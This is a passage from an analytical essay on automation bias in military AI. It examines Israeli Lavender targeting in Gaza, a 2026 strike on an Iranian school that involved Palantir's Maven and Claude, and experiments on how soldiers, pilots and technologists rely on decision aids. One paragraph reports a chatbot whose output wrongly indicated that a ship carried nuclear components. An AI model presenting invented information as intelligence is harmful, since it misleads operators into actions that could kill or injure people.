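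Better checks would have taken longer than 20 seconds, but the delay would usually have added little risk. By the inequality given for the Navy's training, if a name has a 10% chance of being wrong and a check would expose half of such mistakes, the check is worth making unless the delay adds at least five percentage points to the chance of an equally serious harm. An extra hour spent on a low-ranking suspect at home would rarely add that much. The best argument for speed is that delays add up across the whole list, which matters to a commander who believes that Israel must kill thousands of fighters quickly. But that commander must also count the total harm from mistakes, including the deaths of relatives in each house.

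### The Israeli military's reply

In a statement to The Guardian, which also published the officers' accounts, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its directives required analysts to examine targets independently.

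Part of this reply is compatible with the officers' account, because a directive can require an independent examination even if officers spend only a few seconds on it in practice. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

The two sides contradict each other about whether the software predicted who was a militant. The officers' version has some outside support. In 2021, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, published, under a pen name, a book arguing for a machine that would rapidly generate targets from large amounts of data. The book shows that a senior officer wanted such a system, but not how analysts used one two years later. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected would be much better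 evidence of that.

### A school that a database listed as a military site

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab at about 10:45 a.m. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

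The missiles were almost certainly American. Just Security, a law and policy website, reports that experts matched fragments to the Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this war. The US government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump blamed Iran in March, while the military said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

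The school's site had once been part of that base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. Citing a Bloomberg investigation, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a 2018 image that showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed it as a military site. The entry had probably been accurate when an analyst made it, but by the day of the strike it had been wrong for about a decade.

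### Warnings about the record

According to Torpey, an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the note never reached the people who planned the strike.

It is less clear whether the planners themselves received a warning. CNN's sources said, in a story carried by Egypt Independent, that to save time commanders had bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports instead that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, had expected the targeting software to flag old records. It is unclear why they expected this.

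These accounts could all be true of different people. A commander may have waived a warning that a batch of records was old, so that reviewers saw no sign of a problem with the target. Staff who expected the software to flag old records would then have taken the lack of a flag as evidence that the record was current. The Gettysburg's crew made the same mistake with missing friendly symbols.

### What Maven and Claude contributed

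The software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that the system combined radar signals, imagery, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit could best strike a target and generated attack plans, including the weapons to use. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours.

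*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first-day figure averages about one target every 86 seconds. Planners must have had longer to consider each target, since they prepared the opening list before the war. But officials told Bloomberg that the demand for so many strikes at once left less time to confirm targets.

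Maven received the Minab site along with other candidates and recommended it as a target for the first day. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. This is a reasonable defence of the company, but the design was still flawed if users believed Maven was checking something it was not. After the strike, Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. These features have reportedly caught some anomalies, so Minab was probably not the only doubtful record.

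Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, ran inside Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't establish that the school was among them. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. Claude could have summarised the old record, ranked the site above others, or played no part in the strike. Outsiders could find out only if the Pentagon kept Maven's logs and released them.

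Maven's accuracy at recognising images may also have mattered little, because even perfect recognition would not have helped unless someone gave the software a recent image and had it compare the image with the database. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, though those figures are old.

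Torpey describes another episode, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot whose output wrongly indicated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship. None of the accounts of Minab describe an AI system inventing information in this way.

### The unreleased Pentagon findings

The strike, the civilian deaths and the school's long separation from the base are well established, but the claims about bypassed warnings and excessive trust in Maven come mostly from unnamed officials. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not done so by 26 November, according to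 O'Connor.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective. This conclusion does not depend on what Maven did, because the duty to verify a target applies whether a person or a program nominates it. The Iranian state outlet Press TV reports in *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) that Iran says it has also filed lawsuits in the United States and four European countries.

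### Whether the strike needed AI

An old record could have caused the strike even without AI. In May 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers mistook its location for that of a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. Planners working by hand in 2026 could have found the same outdated entry for Minab. The Guards' naval buildings next to the school were a top target, so the site might well have appeared on even a short list.

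AI could still have made such a strike more likely by adding targets. Suppose, using an invented figure, that one record in 1,000 contains an error that would lead to a disaster. A first day with 100 targets would then have about a 10% chance of including at least one such record, and a first day with 1,000 targets would have about a 63% chance, even if the software never made an error of its own. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what militaries already do.

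The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have challenged the record. Torpey reports that its teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. TribLive reports that a Central Command spokesman denied the team was down to one person. It also quotes a former Pentagon official as saying that work on updating the no-strike lists had stopped.

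Even one person working 20 eight-hour days could have spent nearly ten minutes on each of the 1,000 targets, which is enough time to look up a building on Google Maps, where the school was marked. Ten people could have spent 96 minutes on each. According to Torpey, nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

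## Experiments on whether soldiers follow AI recommendations

Israeli officers described approving names from Lavender within seconds, which suggests automation bias. Experiments with soldiers and trainee officers mostly find less of it than one would expect from those accounts, and some find that participants trusted an AI less than a human or ignored it. The experiments have an advantage over wartime memories because researchers control what the AI recommends. But most test whether people follow a wrong answer, not whether they notice that a system no longer suits its surroundings.

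### A nine-country survey of the public

The largest earlier experiment used civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether military aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer.

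After each answer, respondents usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. The adviser was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. These combinations made eight conditions, and a control with no advice made a ninth.

Respondents changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

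The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks. It includes every change of answer, whether the AI corrected or misled the respondent. Also, few respondents were near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

Horowitz and Kahn thought civilians were suitable for the experiment because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently, but a later experiment suggested that military personnel might.

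### West Point cadets and civilians of the same age

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice, in the paper's summary tables | 23% | 14% |
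| Changed their answer, in the paper's main text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The paper gives two rates for changed answers without explaining why, but in both versions the cadets' rate is a little over half the public's. The cadets were also less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice from the AI.

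Some of this difference may come from skill at the task. With two possible answers, the public's 52% in practice was hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Suppose that a person is right with probability *h* and an aid with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the aid is right is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

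If respondents took "extensive testing" to mean that the AI was right 90% of the time, a typical member of the public should have expected it to be right in 89% of the cases where they disagreed with it, and a typical cadet in 73%. The AI was actually right only about half the time, so cadets did well to keep their own answers. But a cadet could have kept them because they were confident at recognising aircraft, without any particular understanding of AI.

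The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so differences in skill are less likely to explain all of it. However, five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

They suggest that West Point's training in warfare, high-stakes decisions and AI made the cadets more discerning, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were less inclined to believe it was more accurate than people. Yet in the adjusted analysis, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The analysis tested only whether following wrong advice rose or fell steadily with AI background, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country survey, but it does not directly support the idea that AI education made the cadets more discerning.

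The groups differed in other ways too. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. The cadets had won places at a selective academy, and fewer than half of those invited took part. To measure the training's effect, researchers would have to give it to some cadets at random and test the rest before they received it. The evidence therefore does not establish the claim in Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

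The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it had not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but it was unrelated to how often the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, because both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. Their counts make this doubtful. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice. The advice would then have been right in roughly 258 of them, and Kahn and colleagues class 229 of those, nearly 90%, as rejections. Since cadets usually got the answer right by themselves, the AI's advice probably matched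 their own answer in most of these rounds. Keeping an answer that matches the advice isn't aversion, so the figures can't establish which error was more common.

### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, gives better evidence of algorithm aversion. The researchers built a replica of a real military targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants assessed intelligence about targets in simulated decisions, and the intelligence came from either an AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

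*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes research in which Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was especially large when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

Shereshevsky connects this with earlier research in which people were reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes were high. The gap between human and AI sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information, which suggests a more specific reason than a simple dislike of machines. Participants may have assumed that a human analyst had considered things missing from a short summary, such as who else was in the building, but not assumed the same of software.

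The comparison shows whether participants trusted the AI less than they trusted a human, but not whether they trusted either one too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they approved 70% of the strikes humans proposed and 60% of those the AI proposed, when only 40% of each deserved approval. The result would count as algorithm aversion, even though participants approved far too many strikes from both sources.

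It is equally hard to tell whether the explanations improved decisions. The abstract describes "more thoughtful evaluations", but being readier to approve an AI's target improves a participant's decisions only if the target is a good one. In another experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions. Much of the increase came when the predictions were wrong, and people's overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. Details that a person can check against other evidence are probably more useful than a persuasive account of why the AI is right.

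The Israeli result is compatible with the accounts of officers who described rushed approvals in Gaza. A person who would hesitate over a single AI recommendation in an experiment might still approve hundreds if the organisation expected it. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that operators had only seconds for each decision, and think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. But they also warn that procedures can require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Unbiased operators who followed such procedures would make the same mistakes as biased ones.

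### Australian trainees and labels on a video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues measured shooting decisions instead of approvals. They tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, an unknown person approached or passed the soldiers, and the trainee could click a mouse to shoot. The rules required trainees to positively identify hostile intent before shooting.

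Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, which draws a box around an object and names it. Whether the labels were right, wrong or absent made no statistically significant difference to how often trainees made the correct decision.

The decisions were hard enough that a correct label could have prevented many mistakes. Read as an ordinary logistic regression, the published results imply that in one set of clear clips, trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera, so they often shot someone who was unarmed. However, the study was small and could have missed a change of up to about ten percentage points in those clips.

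Dobos and colleagues note that they had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which could have led some to ignore every label. The trainees could also see the person, and people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. Either explanation limits how far the result applies to air defence. A Patriot operator cannot see the aircraft and gets much of the information about it from the system whose label is in doubt.

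### Reliance when time is short

People could rely more on a machine when time is short, because checking its advice takes effort. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance on AI, calls the evidence for this "robust" and cites seven studies. One of the seven is by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, pathology researchers who themselves describe the findings as mixed in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They cite work by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on automation when time was short.

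Some of the best evidence that people rely more on automation under time pressure comes from military tasks. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an automated aid. When time was short, they depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, people matching missiles to missions used the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

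The timing of the advice may explain part of the disagreement. In two luggage-screening experiments, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, having less time made their decisions worse, as it did for people with no aid. When the advice came afterwards, the aid protected them from this effect. Unlike in the drone task, time pressure never improved performance, even with a highly reliable aid.

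How easily people can find the answer themselves also seems to matter. Follow-up work to the drone experiment suggested that time pressure helped only when the target was hard to find. If a target is easy to see, a person can often spot it in a few seconds and needs the aid less.

Experiments can also disagree because they measure reliance differently, as the pathology study illustrates. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from an AI. The experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round.

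An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In about 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, an expert who had been correct without the AI gave a wrong answer that matched the AI's prediction. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, so by this measure time pressure did not increase automation bias.

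The researchers also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI. If *I* is the expert's first estimate, *A* is the AI's prediction and *F* is the expert's final estimate, reliance is

|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 50% scores 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Both results can be true, because an expert who moves from 40% towards 60% relies on the AI without crossing the 25% threshold. In the cases of automation bias, the average error in the experts' estimates also rose, from 19 percentage points without the countdown to 28 with it.

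These figures need some caution because there were few cases of automation bias, and some experts might have given a different estimate after two weeks even without an AI. The AI also reduced the experts' average error, so not all reliance on it was a mistake. More experienced experts relied on it less, which would protect them from bad advice but could also make them ignore good advice.

The aircraft experiments add little on this point. In the nine-country survey, respondents changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and more thoroughly hidden aircraft, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

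Time pressure probably increases reliance on an automated aid when people find a task hard to do alone and believe the aid is good at it. Many air-defence decisions fit that description. The drone experiment suggests such reliance would help a Patriot crew facing real missiles but harm one whose system was mislabelling friendly jets.

### Wrong advice and conditions the aid was not built for

None of the military experiments varied the conditions for which the aid was designed. In the aircraft task, the researchers made the advice wrong at random, so respondents could not tell from the situation that the AI had become less reliable. They could catch errors only by checking each picture. The task therefore tested whether people catch a wrong label, but not whether they notice that a whole class of labels has become doubtful.

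The harder rounds completely hid one of the aircraft's features, which changed what respondents could see but not whether the AI was suited to the task. Kahn and colleagues excluded these rounds from their analysis of automation bias because respondents could not verify the advice. But a crew with only a radar track and a failed IFF query is in much the same position.

The pathology study came closer, because its researchers trained the AI on one collection of breast-cancer images and then also used it on images from two other collections, one of them of colorectal cancer. About half of the predictions were highly accurate, while the rest contained substantial errors, which the researchers attribute to differences between the collections. The experts were therefore sometimes using the AI outside the conditions it was trained for. But Rosbach and colleagues did not compare how much the experts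 relied on the AI for kinds of image it had and had not been trained on, so the study does not show whether the experts noticed the mismatch. They have published the participants' answers and details of each image, so other researchers could make a first attempt at that comparison.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that it matters whether people can judge when a military AI is being used as designed, as well as whether the AI is biased. A low rate of following wrong advice does not show that people can make this judgment. A cadet could reject most wrong labels by looking carefully at wings and tails, without knowing which kinds of aircraft the AI handles badly.

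### How a survey differs from a crew under attack

The aircraft task probably made automation bias less likely because respondents gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they had a judgement to defend. The crew that fired on the Tornado, by contrast, saw a missile symbol from the start. The Israeli experiment is more realistic in this respect, since participants saw a recommendation first and then decided whether to approve it.

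Operators also have a longer history with their equipment than survey respondents, who use an unfamiliar AI for a few minutes. A crew may have watched its system work correctly for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

The consequences are different too. The cadets received a tiny amount of course credit for completing the survey, whatever they answered. A crew that wrongly doubts a missile warning may die, and fear of that could make its members follow the machine even if they would have been sceptical in a classroom. Fear might also make an officer distrust the machine, if he is afraid of killing a friendly pilot. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger, because nobody in them was in danger.

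Participants in these experiments also judged alone, whereas crews work in teams. On the Vincennes, officers relied more on what colleagues told them than on the display. Kahn and colleagues suggest using team experiments to study how orders and procedures affect trust in AI.

The aircraft task also left out mistakes that people make when a system shows them nothing, like the Gettysburg crew's mistake about the missing friendly symbols. Respondents could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice, so they could not make that kind of mistake.

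## Experiments with aids used outside their competence

In the 1990s Philip Smith of Ohio State University and his colleagues studied what skilled people do when an aid that handles ordinary cases well is wrong for the case in front of them, which the surveys of soldiers did not cover. The participants were airline pilots, airline dispatchers and blood-bank technologists. They were not in combat, so fear cannot explain their mistakes.

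### A route planner that treated forecasts as certain

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 airline pilots on a program for rerouting aircraft in flight. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines. The program displayed the weather on a map and calculated the time and fuel each route would take. But it treated the forecast as certain, so it could route an aircraft through a forecast gap between two thunderstorms without allowing for the chance that the storms would grow or drift.

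Ten pilots used each of three versions. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in the details. The request version added a tool that found the shortest route within limits the pilot set, such as no more than light turbulence. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed, at the start of each case, a suggested route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

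Every pilot worked through the same four cases. The table shows how many of the ten in each group took the computer's route, and how many worked out detailed routes in more than one direction around the storm.

| | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: tried more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: tried more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
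| Case 3: took the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: tried more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: took the computer's route | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Case 4: tried more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In the first case all 30 pilots flew north of the storm, but most of those who sketched their own route stayed further from it. Layton and colleagues traced this to a point on the map where pilots drawing the route leg by leg had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or keep going. They zoomed in to choose, saw how close the shorter leg ran to the storm, and began to wonder aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots given a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

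All of these pilots presumably knew that forecasts can be wrong, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had never heard about their system's weak spot. Yet many of the pilots didn't use that knowledge until the task made them look closely. Layton and colleagues also failed to apply what they knew. They had predicted in general terms that a suggestion might discourage pilots from thinking about uncertainty, but they did not foresee that it would matter in this case.

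Either northern route was reasonable. The third case was harder because storms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and the automatic version suggested a bad route to the east. That route ran between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. A western route was better, and the program would propose it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain.

Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, although nine of the ten had worked out routes in more than one direction. Several of those who chose it had produced the western route, noticed moderate turbulence at some heights in its last third, and rejected it for that alone. They then went back to the computer's route without asking how certain its gap between the storms was. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen. The computer's early suggestion had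 become the default, and an alternative could replace it only if it had no visible faults.

The label "unknown, assumed enemy" may have had a similar effect on the Vincennes. The crew considered whether the aircraft was an airliner, but the timetable seemed to rule that out, and nobody tested as strictly whether it was an F-14.

The amount of harm the suggestion did is less certain. In Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, one version led "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan, but that was four pilots instead of one. If the versions made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The difference in the first case is much too large to be luck, but the computer's route was acceptable in that case. The experiment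 is therefore strong evidence that a suggestion changes how experts search, but weaker evidence that it leads them into danger.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes with the crew from the ground. Drawing on both groups, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, concluded that seeing a recommendation early in their own evaluation can significantly affect how people read the situation and judge the alternatives.

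Removing the suggestions would not have been a good remedy. In the second case, four of the sketching pilots went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, and three in that group never looked at the winds. In the third case, one pilot drew a route around the entire storm that used 24% more fuel than the better western route. Another chose the poor eastern route without a suggestion, because he picked each leg separately and never compared the full eastern and western routes.

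Airlines now use far more capable planners. During a six-month trial that began in 2020, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from one called Flyways, according to Aerospace America. That rate alone can't show whether they rejected the right suggestions.

### An aid that criticises the user's answer

A suggestion can also come after the person has worked out an answer. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, describes aids that review a decision the user proposes, point out risks and mention alternatives.

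Blood banks were a good place for researchers to compare the two designs. Before a transfusion, a technologist has to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood by mixing the patient's serum with red cells that carry known markers, seeing which cells react, and ruling out antibodies one by one. A rule such as "no reaction, so no antibody" works for most patients but can fail when an antibody reacts only weakly.

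*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot study, first published in 1996, that tested two roles for the computer with 32 certified technologists. The computer either completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked, or monitored the technologist's own analysis and criticised it. Technologists made 29% more errors when the computer completed parts of the analysis than when it criticised their work.

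In a separate experiment, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested whether a critic is better than no computer at all, which the previous result doesn't show. Across four cases, technologists who had a critiquing system misdiagnosed significantly less often than those who had no decision support (p < 0.000005).

This is probably because technologists who have done the analysis themselves can compare it with the computer's warning. If the computer has already ruled out an antibody, the technologist would have to go back over a finished step, usually without any sign that it needs checking.

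A critic depends on the same knowledge as an aid that gives answers, though. If its rules don't cover a weak antibody, it will give no warning when the technologist misses one, and the technologist may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the answer is right. The Gettysburg's crew drew a similar conclusion from missing friendly symbols. A critic with bad rules can also lead someone to abandon a correct answer.

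The Vincennes's computer had the right height for Flight 655, so a critic that compared spoken reports with the track could have flagged the error as soon as someone reported a descent. In the Tornado shootdown, however, the computer had the wrong label, and the same kind of check would have wrongly flagged a Patriot operator who called the track an aircraft.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

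A simpler change is to hide the advice until the user has committed to an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people, as one of three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. As a group, the designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with just explaining the AI's reasoning. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this most, so a military that let its crews choose their own displays might well lose the benefit.

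The luggage-screening experiments, in which late advice protected people from time pressure, point the same way.

Forming a view before seeing the label takes time, which an air-defence crew may not have. In the earlier example with invented distances, a crew had to launch within 50 seconds against a missile and 230 against a jet. Suppose the operator needs 40 seconds to form a view from the track's speed, height and course. That leaves 190 seconds to compare the view with the label if the object is a jet, but only ten if it is a missile, and the operator doesn't yet know which it is. Nobody could do this for forty tracks at once. Crews could probably manage it only for the few tracks they were close to shooting at, with the label appearing after a set time whether or not they had formed a view.

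An operator's judgment also adds less if it relies on the same data and threat profile the computer uses, because the two will tend to agree even when both are wrong.

### Practice with failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tried to improve checking through training instead. They had 24 participants run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail. The researchers then recorded how much of the necessary information participants looked at to verify each diagnosis, and eventually had the aid give a wrong one.

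Participants who had experienced failures checked significantly more. But participants in general still checked less than they needed to, and the training did not reliably prevent them from following the wrong diagnosis. Looking at more of the evidence makes people more likely to notice a contradiction, but they can still miss it.

After 2003, the Army told Patriot trainees that the system could be wrong and added incidents like the shootdowns to the course. Telling trainees about errors is close to the training that Bahner and colleagues gave the group that checked less. The unannounced surprises that the Defense Science Board wanted in drills would be closer to the training given to the group that checked more.

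The effect of seeing an aid fail probably wears off as well, since people tend to grow complacent with a consistently accurate aid. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose that a system for submarine crews should regularly require a person to review cases the computer would otherwise handle alone. This seems sensible, although they have not tested it, and each forced review uses attention that a busy crew may need elsewhere.

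### Practice that requires evidence

Training can also require people to gather evidence. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) gave people a machine-learning aid for judging ships' movement patterns. At first, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Later, they could decide how much to do of each.

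When given the choice, participants collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still did better than in trials without the aid. The aid alone may have improved their decisions, so this comparison does not show how much the training contributed. Comparing them with a group that had the aid but not the compulsory training would separate the two effects.

The drop in evidence-gathering suggests that training may struggle to build lasting habits. The Navy's trials of its course did not establish whether officers kept up the habits it taught. A procedure that requires a specific check before firing doesn't depend on habit in the same way, but it takes time in every engagement, even when the label is right.

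Patton and colleagues also wanted people to use their aid more, since operators often leave useful automation switched off. Training that encourages use could backfire if the aid later became unsuited to its surroundings, unless operators kept gathering evidence even as they trusted it.

### Stating how reliable the aid is

Another approach is to give the operator a number. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) studied an aid that queries a soldier's transponder, much as identification friend or foe (IFF) systems do for aircraft, and reports "unknown" if it receives no correct reply.

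In the experiment, 24 participants identified targets in a simulation, sometimes with the aid and sometimes without it. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted better, becoming more willing to treat an "unknown" as hostile when that answer was reliable and less willing when it wasn't. A printed or displayed reliability figure takes almost no time to use during an engagement, a large advantage over the other remedies.

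Participants' reliance on the aid was related to how much they trusted its answers, but not directly to how reliable they believed it was. So an operator might remember the aid's reliability figure correctly and still act on a general feeling about the machine.

A more serious difficulty is obtaining the figure outside an experiment. Wang and colleagues could tell participants the true figure because they controlled the simulation. In the field, as with Patriot's missile labels, it depends on how many friends and enemies are present. If the aid reports every enemy and one friend in ten as unknown, 91% of its unknowns are enemies when the two sides are equal in number, but only 33% are when friends outnumber enemies 20 to 1.

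A label reading "91% reliable" would therefore become dangerously wrong when the unit moved, but would look as authoritative as before. It would be one more design assumption for the operator to check. Newer software still has this problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) review evidence that displays of certainty affect how much people rely on an AI, but they note that engineers still struggle to compute reliable certainty figures for language models.

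The figure has to change with the conditions to stay accurate, but in most of these cases the operator's console did not monitor those conditions.

### Machines that track their own assumptions

*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2022) describes assumption-alignment tracking, a four-step method for checking whether a robot's assumptions fit its situation.

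1. The designers go through the robot's decision-making software and list what it takes for granted. Navigation software might assume that the floor is flat and that obstacles stand still.
2. They build a checker for each assumption, a small program that estimates from sensor data how well the assumption holds at that moment.
3. The robot performs its task many times in varied conditions, and the designers store the checkers' outputs along with the result of each run.
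4. On a new run, the robot compares its current outputs with the stored ones and predicts how well it will do from what happened in similar conditions.

A weighted average is one simple way to do the last step. Let *s* be 1 for a past run that succeeded and 0 for one that failed, and let *w* be a weight that is larger the more closely that run's checker outputs match the current ones. The predicted chance of success is

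*p* = Σ*ws* / Σ*w*,
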